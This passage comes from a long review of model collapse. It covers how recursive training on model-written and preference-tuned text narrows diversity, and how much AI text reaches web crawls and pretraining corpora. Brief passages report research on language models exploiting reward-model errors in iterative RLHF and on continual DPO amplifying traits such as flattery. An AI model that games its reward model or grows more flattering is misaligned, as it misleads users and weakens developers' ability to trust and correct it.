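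Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, directly measured how varied model outputs were in vocabulary, meaning and grammar. They trained six generations of a slightly larger OPT model to write news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. To measure grammatical diversity, they turned each sentence into a tree of its grammatical relations and calculated how much the trees differed. Diversity fell over the generations, and it fell most on the most creative tasks. Each model after the first trained only on its predecessor's text, which Guo's team acknowledged was a simplification. The section on opinions covers later recursive experiments by Kovač and colleagues.

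### Replacing the old data or adding to it

Web text from before ChatGPT still exists, and developers can keep training on it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two ways of using model-generated text at each generation, either replacing the earlier data or adding to it. The researchers pretrained small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset as large as the original. Error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them.

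The team also proved a version of this for linear regression. Under replacement, the error after k generations is k times the first generation's error. Under accumulation, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times that error. This is because generation k contributes only 1/k of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/k² as much squared error as the first generation's, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6.

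In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) calculated how much variety survives in a simple case, where the model is a bell curve and each generation adds n samples to the pool. Accumulating data this way nearly stops the loss of variety by chance. The expected share of the original variance that remains in the long run is sin(x)/x, where x = π/√n, which gives 84% for n = 10 and 98% for n = 100. The same calculation applies to Gini diversity.

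A developer may not have enough compute to train on an ever-growing pool, so Kazdan's team also tried training each model on a fixed-size sample of it. Error was higher than with the full pool, but it usually levelled off, whereas it kept rising when new data replaced the old.

They also fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on different mixtures of real and synthetic answers. Both the number and the share of real examples mattered. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, a small amount of synthetic data helped. With plenty of real examples, adding synthetic data almost always hurt, and removing all of it sometimes helped more than doubling the real data did.

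These language-model experiments are good evidence against runaway error but weak evidence about variety, because they measured average error, which can hide the loss of rare items. Gerstgrasser's team saw signs of this loss in an image generator trained on photos of faces. When data accumulated, the generated faces still varied in major traits such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

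A further problem is that both teams pretrained on TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote. The "real" data in these runs was already the output of post-trained models, so the runs can't show what happens when such text first enters a human corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, don't expect a catastrophic rise in error on the web, but they expect some real tail data to disappear. They leave open how much and how quickly.

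### How much human text is enough?

If models add text to the web and people stop writing, the human share of an accumulating corpus falls towards zero. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, study the more hopeful case in which people keep writing. Each round adds new human and model text to everything gathered so far. Let α be the synthetic share of each round's new text, and suppose that the error of a model trained on n clean samples falls as n^(−r). They prove that the distance between the model and the human distribution after t rounds falls at least as fast as t^(−m), where m is the smaller of r and 1 − α, apart from a logarithmic factor when r = 1 − α.

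The human share lowers the pool's error through averaging. If we ignore the model's own learning error, new text has on average α times the error of the current model, because the human part has none. The new text makes up about 1/t of the pool, so round t multiplies the pool's error by 1 − (1 − α)/t. Over many rounds, these factors multiply to roughly t^(−(1−α)).

Convergence can be extremely slow. If 90% of new text is synthetic, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many rounds. If half is synthetic, it takes four times as many, provided the model's own learning rate isn't the limit.

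Wang's team tested the idea by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter GPT model on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. With no human text, the variety of its word sequences fell almost to zero. With 10% human text in each round, the variety largely remained and predictions on real articles kept improving. The theory doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, the error measure that language models normally minimize in pretraining, so the experiment is more relevant evidence for these models. Even under the theorem, if the incoming "real" text has a fixed skew, the models converge on the skewed distribution.

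An even stronger-sounding result appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, according to ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* reports that a single outside data point can prevent collapse. The preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), proves this for some exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. But every round of retraining has to include an outside point.

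Some diversity can also be lost even when collapse is prevented. Suppose 20% of human examples use the river metaphor, and each round of training includes one human example and a very large number of model-written ones. Under the preprint's formula, the metaphor's share never gets stuck at zero or 100%, and its long-run average is 20%. But the share varies widely, and is below 1% about a fifth of the time. On average, the series keeps two thirds of the original Gini diversity. With ten human examples per round, it would keep 95%. Jangjoo's team cautions that large neural networks work in a very different regime from these simple models.

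Many models also train on one another's text from the web. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents them as a network and finds that a model collapses when text from an unstable source can reach it, even through other models. A model trained entirely on synthetic text can remain stable if its sources are stable.

### Which reassurances assume unbiased text?

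The estimate of trillions of models, the regression bound, the formula for surviving variance, and the theorems from Wang's and Jangjoo's teams all assume that a model's published text is an unbiased sample of what it learned. Individual samples may vary by chance, but on average each item appears as often as the model's learned probabilities imply. Errors can therefore cancel out or fade as more data arrives.

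In the less strict language-model experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also generated stories at a temperature of 0.3, and accumulation still kept average error from rising. They didn't test human-selected text or preference-tuned models, and they listed human filtering as future work. Wang and colleagues' theory also doesn't cover selection, editing or RLHF.

*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves how much this assumption matters. In its setup, the model adds its own samples to a dataset, and no data are removed. At a temperature of exactly 1, the learned probabilities drift only a limited distance, as long as learning errors also average out. At any lower temperature, an accurate learner almost always ends up with one output dominating the dataset. Neither keeping the old data nor adding a small flow of outside data prevents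 this, but a large enough flow does.

When models write at a low temperature, the amount of human text in each corpus affects how much variety is lost. Suppose people use the more common of two metaphors 60% of the time, and each model learns its corpus perfectly but writes at a temperature of 0.7. If half of every new corpus is human text, that metaphor's share of the corpus settles at about 66%. If only a tenth is human text, the share reaches 84% after five generations and settles at about 94%. At a temperature of 1, it would stay at 60% on average in both cases.

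Post-trained text breaks the same assumption even at a temperature of 1, because the boost g has shifted the odds away from what the base model learned from its corpus. If developers keep tuning towards similar preferences, the bias goes in the same direction in every generation, and collecting more such text doesn't average it out.

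## Does the loss compound when the recycled text has been preference-tuned?

The loss can compound if the same preferences shape every generation and make the favored answers more likely each time. Human text in the corpus limits how much the base model narrows, and post-training may bring every new model to the same behavior instead of adding to what its base model already favors.

### Picking a favorite, then training on it

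In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which people choose what the next model learns from. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB includes only the enlarged pictures.

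Each round of their loop has three steps:

1. The current model produces K answers.
2. A person picks one of them. If r(x) is the reward of answer x, the probability of picking x is exp( r(x) ) divided by the sum of the same term over all K answers. For K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry rule.
3. The next model trains on the picked answers and learns their distribution exactly.

Suppose the model gives two answers equally often, and people prefer the first 60% of the time. With K = 2, half of the pairs contain the same answer twice, so people have a choice only in the other half, and the first answer's share rises from 50% to 55%. With a very large K, people almost always see both answers, and the share rises to 60%. One round cannot multiply an answer's probability by more than K, so a small K slows the narrowing.

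For very large K, each round of picking multiplies the odds between two answers by exp( r(y) − r(y′) ), and t rounds raise that factor to the power t. RLHF reaches the same distribution in one step with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking match RLHF at β = 0.1, which turns a 60 to 40 preference into 98.3 to 1.7. With K = 2, ten rounds bring the preferred answer to 89%. This happens without anyone in the loop training a reward model, because people keep the answers they like and the next model imitates them.

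Ferbach's team also proved that the reward keeps rising at a pace that depends on how much it varies between answers, so the gains stop once that variation is gone. For very large K, the average of exp(r) grows each round by its variance divided by its average. In the example, exp(r) is 1.5 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the first round raises the average by 0.05. After ten rounds hardly any variance is left, and the next gain is only 0.003. For smaller K, the team proved a minimum gain that is also proportional to the variance.

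Eventually, only the answers with the highest reward remain, in their original proportions relative to one another. With a slight preference of 51 to 49, the preferred answer takes about 97 rounds to reach 98%, even when K is very large.

### When human text stays in the mix

Ferbach's team also analyzed a mixture in which a share α of each corpus is picked model output and the rest comes from a fixed reference, such as human data. If each pick is made from K answers and α is below 1/K, no answer's probability can exceed (1 − α)/(1 − αK) times its reference probability. The team's theorem limits the KL divergence between the model and the reference to the logarithm of this ratio. With four answers to choose from and a synthetic share of 10%, no answer can become more than 1.5 times as likely as it is in the reference.

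The model's shift away from the human distribution persists, though, as long as people like some answers better than others. The average of exp(r) stays above its value in the human data by at least a fixed amount, which is proportional to α(1 − α)² and to the variance of exp(r) in that data.

Ferbach's team did not show that the mixed loop converges. Zhao, Fu and Pham proved that it converges to a single end state when α is below 1/K (*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, 2025). For infinite K, they proved convergence at any synthetic share below 100%, provided the best-liked answers occur in the human data. For finite K and a larger α, it is still unknown whether the loop converges. They also found that without human text, a tiny change in taste can change which answer dominates the end state. Human text prevents this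 in the cases where they proved convergence.

The experiments in Ferbach's paper used simple clouds of points and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's score for "airplane", the image generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. In another run, the team rewarded any picture the classifier was confident about, whatever its class. The classes still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was surer of some than of others. When two thirds of the training data were real photographs, the classes stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

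The confidence experiment suggests that a preference for polished prose could make some opinions rarer because people tend to express them less smoothly, even if no rater objects to the opinions themselves. But Ferbach's team didn't test a language model, so for text this remains an inference from the mathematics.

### A toy model of the loop

A smaller model makes it possible to put numbers on the whole loop, including post-training. It is an illustration rather than a published result, although its equation is the two-option, large-K case of one that Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyze. Let p be the share of the time that a base model uses some favored option, such as a phrase or a view. The next base model's share is

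p(next) = (1 − α) · p(human) + α · f(p), with f(p) = g·p / (g·p + 1 − p)

- p(human) is the option's share in human text, which stays fixed.
- α is the synthetic share of the corpus.
- g is the boost. Here it covers everything between the base model and the published text, including sampling settings and people's choice of what to publish.
- f(p) is the option's share in the text that the tuned model contributes.

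If humans use an option half the time and g = 4, the first base model, trained only on human text, uses it 50% of the time, and the first assistant uses it 80% of the time. The table gives the rates for later models.

| Synthetic share α | Base model, long run | Tuned model, long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 98% |
| 1 | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

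At a synthetic share of 10%, recycling adds two points to the 30 that post-training adds by itself, and nearly all of that increase appears in the next generation. The result is similar for the river metaphor. With a human share of 20% and g = 16, the assistant's share starts at 80% and ends at about 85%, while the base model's settles at about 27%. So for an option that is already common, the assistant's own post-training matters far more than inheritance, unless models write a large part of the corpus.

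Rare phrases can behave very differently, because f(p) is close to g·p when p is tiny. Model text then contributes about α·g·p to the phrase's frequency in the next corpus. If αg is below 1, the phrase settles at roughly (1 − α)/(1 − αg) times its human frequency. If αg is above 1, each generation of models passes on more of the phrase than the last base model had, so the phrase becomes more frequent until it is no longer rare.

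Suppose humans use a phrase in one of every 10,000 texts where it would fit, and the synthetic share is 10%. The threshold for the boost g is then 10. The table tracks the phrase for one boost below the threshold and one above it. Generation 0 consists of the first base model, trained only on human text, and the assistant built on it.

| Generation | Base, g = 5 | Tuned, g = 5 | Base, g = 25 | Tuned, g = 25 |
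|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 0.05% | 0.010% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.016% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 0.09% | 1.3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.018% | 0.09% | 6.0% | 62% |

Human text makes up 90% of the corpus in both cases. With g = 5, the frequency of the phrase in the base model less than doubles, but with g = 25 the base model ends up using it about 600 times as often as humans do, and the assistant uses it in most of its texts.

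Even a slight preference among raters can produce a boost above 10. At β = 0.1, the RLHF formula gives g ≈ 11 when 56% of raters prefer an answer with the phrase over one without it. But g measures the phrase's advantage over its alternatives. If post-training favors ten stock openings about equally, each has little advantage over the other nine, and none of them can displace the others.

The relevant α also varies by type of text. For a phrase that fits product descriptions, it is the synthetic share of product descriptions, which could be far above or below the synthetic share of the whole corpus. One stock phrase could therefore spread while another with an equal boost does not, even in the same corpus.

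In this toy model, human writers supply (1 − α) times an option's human frequency in every generation. At α = 0.1, the base model therefore keeps at least 90% of each option's human share, even if no assistant ever produces that option. The favored phrase can still become much more common, and an assistant built on that base model may hardly ever use the neglected options. Most of the loss of range happens in post-training, and the base model retains the options that the assistant rarely uses.

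### Old model text slows the climb

The toy model assumes that the latest assistant writes all the synthetic text. Real corpora also contain output from earlier assistants, which used the phrase less. If every generation adds the same amount of model text to a growing pool, and human text grows in step so that α stays constant, the threshold is still αg = 1, but above it the share of a rare phrase grows much more slowly. After t generations, the share is roughly proportional to t^(αg − 1), instead of being multiplied by αg each generation.

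With αg = 2.5, a hundredfold increase takes between five and six generations when new model text replaces old. When model text accumulates, the same increase takes about 22 times as many generations as have already passed. Keeping old data can stop average error from growing, but it only delays the effect of a systematic preference, although the delay may be long.

### Does post-training multiply or reset?

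The formula for f assumes that post-training multiplies whatever odds the base model has. If developers instead train each model until it gives the favored answer 80% of the time, regardless of how often the base model gave it, later base models inherit the preference but it doesn't compound. At a synthetic share of 50%, the base model's rate of favored answers rises from 50% to 65% in the next generation and stays there, because the assistant's rate is always 80%. Even a fully synthetic corpus would raise the base model's rate only to 80%.

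Real post-training probably lies between these cases. Preference tuning multiplies odds, but it usually follows SFT on a large, fixed set of examples, which acts more like a reset. If SFT erased every skew of the base model, preference tuning would start from the same odds in each generation. Skews that survive SFT would still grow. A reset can also leave a model narrow, as it did for the Olmo 3 Think model, but this narrowing doesn't increase with each generation.

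This protection fails if the SFT examples come from earlier assistants. Suppose each new assistant learns to copy its predecessor's answers during SFT, and preference tuning then multiplies the odds of a favored option by four. If that option starts at 50%, it reaches 80% in the first assistant, 94% in the second and 98% in the third. This happens without any recycled text from the web, and human text in the pretraining corpus may do little to stop it.

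Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the contrast on Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect.) They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or a mystical tone they called "bliss", then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Another language model scored the trait on a scale up to 100. They counted the trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above the first trait-bearing model's.

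In the supervised experiments, each cycle started again from the original model and trained it to imitate the latest output. Most traits held steady or faded. With enough examples, the bliss trait lasted for 20 cycles without growing. When the researchers trained base models on free-form documents, the setup closest to pretraining, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. The amplification that did occur under supervised fine-tuning often failed to replicate. When the researchers repeated the later cycles with new random seeds, optimism grew in none of ten repeats and flattery grew in five of ten. When they also retrained the first model with the trait, no repeat reproduced the growth.

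The DPO experiments, which treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, gave different results. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, traits grew under a wide range of settings and became extreme in some runs. The answers mostly stayed coherent, though sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. There was still some growth in one configuration, but it stopped after the second cycle.

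These results fit the toy model. In the supervised experiments, nobody selected among the outputs, so g was about 1. A trait could persist but not grow, and imperfect copying weakened it. In continual DPO, each cycle started where the last had ended and pushed further. Restarting removed the accumulated change, and Roe and colleagues recommend it as a defense.

Pretraining a new base model from scratch may not be a safe restart, because in the web loop the corpus changes between generations and can carry the skew into the new weights. Testing this would require training a base model on documents from a preference-tuned model, applying the same preferences again, and repeating the process. Roe's team tested the two steps separately, with a handful of traits, 12 questions per trait and far less data than pretraining uses. Their DPO setup also assumed that people always prefer the newest model's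 answers, which is a stronger signal than real raters provide.

### How far to trust the numbers

The toy model makes three large assumptions: each base model learns its corpus perfectly, g never changes, and developers don't filter the data. A phrase found in one of every 10,000 texts may disappear by chance before it spreads, as in the previous section. A model may also learn that a phrase belongs to a certain kind of page, such as marketing copy, and use it only there. Filtering could lower α by removing model text, or raise it if the filter wrongly rates fluent assistant prose as high quality.

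The boost is the least certain of the three. If developers notice a verbal tic and penalize it, g can fall below 1, making the phrase rarer in assistants' output than in the base model's. Users may also tire of a phrase they once liked. The long-run figures for g = 25 depend on raters still favoring a phrase after it has appeared in most of what they read, which seems unlikely for a memorable expression but more plausible for features that readers hardly notice, such as a paragraph structure or a cautious tone.

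People's tastes could also drift towards what the model produces, a case that Wei and colleagues study. Without human or other real data, whichever taste starts ahead then comes to dominate. In one of their CIFAR-10 runs, users began with a taste for airplanes, and the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. In another, users began with a taste for cats, and cats came to dominate. When real photographs made up 90% of each round's data, the mix stayed close to even in both cases.

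They proved that the outcome no longer depends on the starting point once the synthetic share is small enough, but even for mild choices (a sharpness setting of 1 in their formula), the proof covers only shares below about 0.3%. Their main experiments used a setting of 5 and stayed stable at 10%, so the real limit is much higher than the proven one. At a synthetic share of 50%, with evenly mixed real photographs, four classes that the users hadn't favored each fell from 10% to between 5.9% and 7.7%, a noticeable loss but not a collapse.

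A reward model can also make the boost change over time. Some developers retrain the reward model on ratings of the latest language model's answers. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) how the language model can then exploit the reward model's errors, and how retraining on the resulting answers can reinforce those errors. A stock phrase that the reward model overrates could gain a larger boost over time, even if people's tastes stay the same. They proposed a penalty that prevents this and tested it in simulations and on a language model with about a billion parameters.

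### Can disagreement preserve variety?

So far, everyone has used the same reward to choose. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied groups with different preferences. In each selection, one reward applies with probability q and a conflicting one with probability 1 − q. They proved that under certain conditions the loop keeps both groups' favorites, even with no human text.

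This works because each group contributes a fixed share of the next corpus. If a group's favorite becomes rare, its members still choose it whenever it appears among the many answers they see, so their contribution contains far more of it than the model's output did. This effect is stronger the rarer the favorite is. With a single shared reward, there is no such effect to restore the answers that the reward disfavors.

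A two-option version of their rule shows how much disagreement this takes. Suppose a minority fraction q of users favors option A, the rest favor option B, and each group multiplies the odds of its favorite by g. With very large K and no human text, A's share settles at (q(g + 1) − 1)/(g − 1), if this lies between 0 and 1. The table gives the result for three values of q.

| Minority that favors A | A's share, g = 1.5 | A's share, g = 4 | A's share, g = 100 |
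|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 30% | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| 45% | 25% | 42% | 45% |

A minority with strong tastes gets roughly its fair share, but one with mild tastes loses its preferred option entirely unless it makes up more than 1/(g + 1) of the users, which is 40% at g = 1.5. Disagreement therefore protects firmly held views better than slight preferences in wording.

The team's experiments show the same weakness. On CIFAR-10, an even split between two groups that favored different classes kept an effective number of 3.0 of the ten classes. A 40 to 60 split kept 2.2, and a 30 to 70 split kept 1.04, almost the same as with a single preference. Five equally weighted preferences kept 5.4. The team also retrained GPT-2 with two groups that wanted texts of different lengths. Text lengths stayed more varied when the two targets were further apart. GPT-2 is a real language model,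 but length is a much simpler trait than wording or opinion.

Disagreement preserves variety only if each group applies its own preferences consistently and separately influences what enters the corpus. Zhao and colleagues instead modeled disagreement as random variation in how people score each answer. In the large-K version of their model, this variation averages out into one overall score per answer, and without human text the loop still collapses to the highest-scoring answers.

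Standard RLHF doesn't meet that second condition, because one reward model combines all the raters' preferences into a single score. Publication on the web is closer to Falahati's setup, since every community can post what it likes. But people can only choose among the answers they see, and if post-training has reduced the minority's favorite to one answer in a thousand, a user who looks at two or three drafts will rarely see it.

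### Many models instead of one

A single chain, in which each model learns only from its predecessor, is also a simplification, since models train on one another's text. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two models that learn from their own and each other's output. With enough real data, the pair settles into a stable state. But more human selection for one model doesn't always bring that model closer to its users' preferences, because the selection also changes the other model, whose text returns as training data. This indirect effect can weaken or outweigh the direct one. Selection that always narrows an isolated model may therefore narrow it less, or broaden it, when models interact.

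Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, extended the analysis to networks of any size, with no selection by preference. They found that exchanging text makes models more alike, and that the effect is stronger when the exchange is denser. In the simplest case, every model takes a share α of its data equally from all models and the rest from its own human source. The variance between the models then falls to (1 − α)² of the variance between their human sources, which is 81% when α is 10% and 25% when α is 50%. The paper's experiments with four image generators showed broadly the same pattern.

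That result concerns variance between models, not within one model's answers. A model that learns from other models can give more varied answers while becoming more like those models. If one company's sources compare time to a river and another's compare it to a thief, both companies' next models may use both metaphors. Each model would then be more varied than before, but users would no longer find a new metaphor by switching between them.

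In the toy model, a network of assistants resembles a single chain when their developers tune towards similar tastes. If all companies train on the same web text, a rare phrase spreads when α times the average boost exceeds 1, where the average is weighted by each assistant's share of the model-written text. Suppose one assistant writes a fifth of that text and boosts a phrase 25-fold, while the others leave its frequency unchanged. The average boost is 5.8, so at a synthetic share of 10% the phrase stays rare. If all the assistants boost it 25-fold, it spreads as it would in a single chain.

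## How does post-trained text get into pretraining data, and how much of it is there?

Whether a stock phrase spreads depends on both the boost and the synthetic share α. Post-trained text reaches pretraining corpora in three ways. People publish assistants' answers on the web, where crawlers collect them. Developers have models write or rewrite text for pretraining. Developers also add instructions and model-written answers to the last stages of pretraining. Researchers have estimated how many web pages contain model-written text, but these estimates don't give the share of training tokens that such text makes up.

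### Model text on the web

An AI-text detector flagged 10% of the English-language pages that Pew Research Center sampled from the July 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive that is a major source of training data. Pew sampled 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots dating from January 2021 to July 2026. The detector, Open Pangram, scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). Pew counted every page that scored at least 0.2, so the 10% includes pages that people wrote and a model edited.

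Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. But only 10 to 15% of pages have a date, and Pew notes that dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when the web held very little AI text. Pangram's commercial detector flagged almost none of them. False positives at that rate hardly affect a total of 10%, but they could account for much of the roughly 1% that Pew found on .edu and .gov sites.

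Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported much higher figures in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages and estimated that 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and 8.1 points a year since then.

| Pages | Pew Research Center, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
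|---|---|---|
| English only | 10% (July) | 32.8% |
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both teams used Open Pangram, so the gap must come mostly from how they used it. Visokay's team left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which made up 42% of the archive, and corrected for the AI text that detectors miss. In tests on unfamiliar data, Open Pangram caught about 73% of fully AI-generated English text. Subtracting a 1% false-alarm rate from Pew's 10% and correcting for the misses gives about 13%. If all the flagged pages were also long enough for Visokay's study, the figure rises to about 22%, still well below 32.8%. Visokay's team also set the detector to flag pages more readily, and it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. They corrected for these false alarms too, but the looser setting may have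 caught lightly edited pages that Pew's missed. The AI share of English pages is probably between a tenth and a third.

Pew also counted some typical features of AI writing on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and Oxford commas from 34 to 56. A list of words that models favor, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 to 26. The pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. The starting values are unreliable because few pages in an early 2023 snapshot could have been published after November 2022. Use of the listed words had nearly doubled by late 2023 and rose much less after that, whereas the rise in em dashes came almost entirely after 2024. Some of the increase may also come from people who have picked up these habits from assistants, but later models can learn them from the web either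 way.

### What people choose to publish

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only new websites. It uses 33 monthly samples of English text from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025. By mid-2025, its detector classified about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

These sites were more alike in meaning than non-AI sites, with an average embedding similarity of 0.070 between two sites, compared with 0.053. They were also more positive, with an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34. In months with more AI text, sites across the whole sample were more alike in meaning and more positive. The team found no significant rise in factual errors or in similarity of style.

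The finding on meaning is weaker evidence of narrowing than it looks. Both similarity scores are very low because random websites have little in common, and AI sites may cover fewer subjects without saying more similar things about any one of them. The finding on style is also weak because the team compared which three-character sequences appeared in each text, which could easily miss a stock phrase or a repeated paragraph structure.

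There is some evidence that machine-written sites cover different subjects from other sites. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) classified each site using the text of 15 of its pages, and found that 20.9% of the sites archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written. About 80% of the machine-written sites in their archive sample had a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or showing ads, compared with 60% of other sites. Personal sites were rarely machine-written. The true share of machine-written sites is probably higher than 20.9%, because the detector missed every test site that He and Govindan generated with some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

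One owner had 18 machine-written sites with more than 290,000 posts in total, and each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs. A few publishers like this could make α far higher for egg recipes than for the web as a whole, which would help a stock phrase spread among those recipes.

People who post the best of several drafts give popular phrasings a further advantage, but the owner of 290,000 posts can hardly have compared several drafts of each. Owners of such sites probably publish the assistant's text almost unchanged and mainly select subjects and formats that earn money. Selection by taste may therefore be weakest where people publish the most model text.

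### Why a share of pages is not a share of tokens

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects. He and Govindan applied typical filters to 50 million pages archived since 2020. Requiring at least 200 tokens of English text left 32% of the pages. Quality rules designed for training data reduced this to 27%, and removing pages that mostly repeated others on the same site left 21%. If model-written pages pass such filters more or less often than human-written pages, their share of the training data will differ from their share of the crawl.

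Suppose 10 of every 100 crawled pages are model-written and average 900 tokens each, while the human-written pages average 600. Models then wrote 14% of the tokens. If filters keep 20% of the human-written pages and 40% of the model-written ones, the model-written share of tokens rises to 25%. If they keep 20% and 10% instead, it falls to 8%. Mixing in older text also lowers the share. If this crawl supplies a tenth of the final tokens and the rest comes from before ChatGPT, a share of 25% becomes 2.5%.

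Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, probably does little to reduce narrowing. It is usually based on matching wording, so a thousand versions of one story in different words could all remain in the data.

AI text is less common on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other well-linked domains link to them. They found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected. The two least connected groups, which include many small businesses and personal sites, accounted for about four fifths of the growth since 2021. A developer who gives well-linked sites more weight would therefore get a smaller share of AI text than one who samples pages at random.

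### Filters that favor assistant-like prose

Many developers also use a classifier, a small model that scores each document for quality, and keep only the highest-scoring documents. The classifier learns to score quality from examples, some of which come from assistants.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes an influential filter of this kind. Its developers trained it on 200,000 good examples and, as bad examples, 200,000 random web documents. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants. The other half were questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, each with its top-voted answer. The filter scores a page by how closely it resembles the good examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes these as mostly instructions and answers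 rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose.

Other projects have also used the filter. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, filtered their training data with it. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second classifier, trained on other synthetic data and on text that a language model had rated as educational.

This kind of filter can narrow a corpus even if people wrote every page, because it favors writing that resembles an assistant's answers. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples gave many clear, informative texts a 0% chance of being high quality. The classifier may have learned to treat news articles and other text outside the question-and-answer format as poor.

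In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested more directly whether rewriting by a post-trained model helps a page pass a quality filter. They had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. On three widely used filters, which rate educational value from 0 to 5, the average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a pass mark of 3, between 5% and 7% of the documents went from failing to passing.

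The experiment shows that filters favor a polished style that assistants can easily produce. It doesn't show that they favor every kind of assistant text, because the model was instructed to write like Wikipedia. Part of the problem is that such filters are trained on a language model's ratings. On 100 documents, chosen because rewriting had changed their scores a lot, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the language model did.

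In the toy model, a filter that keeps model-written pages at twice the rate of human-written ones doubles the odds that a page in the corpus is model-written. A model-written share of 10% becomes 18%, and the boost a rare phrase needs to spread falls from 10 to 5.5.

### Text that developers make for pretraining

Developers have run short of good web text, so many of them now use models to generate more. A model can write documents from scratch, such as textbook chapters on a list of topics. It can also rephrase existing pages, for example by turning a badly written page about bicycle repair into a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Rephrasing is now more common, because the source pages supply the facts and some of the variety, and a small model can do it.

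In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), the data-curation company DatologyAI tested BeyondWeb, its method for rephrasing web pages into synthetic training data. It compared models trained on ordinary web text with models trained on mixtures that were 40% synthetic. With 8 billion parameters and 180 billion training tokens, the BeyondWeb model averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks, 7.1 points more than the web-only model, and it matched that model's final score after 23 billion tokens. DatologyAI sells this kind of curation, and the pages it rephrased came from a better-filtered source than the web text in the comparison, so rephrasing may not explain the whole improvement. The paper also lists Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using rephrased text or benefiting from it.

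In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts, the generator models and the source text separately. In most runs, they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them rephrased. Training on pages rewritten as math problems, tables, lists of questions or tutorials gave better benchmark scores than training on any of the web corpora they tried.

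They then varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%. Scores were higher than the best web corpus's 13.8 at every share, and peaked at 16.8 when the share was 60 to 80%. These results give a developer little reason to keep α low.

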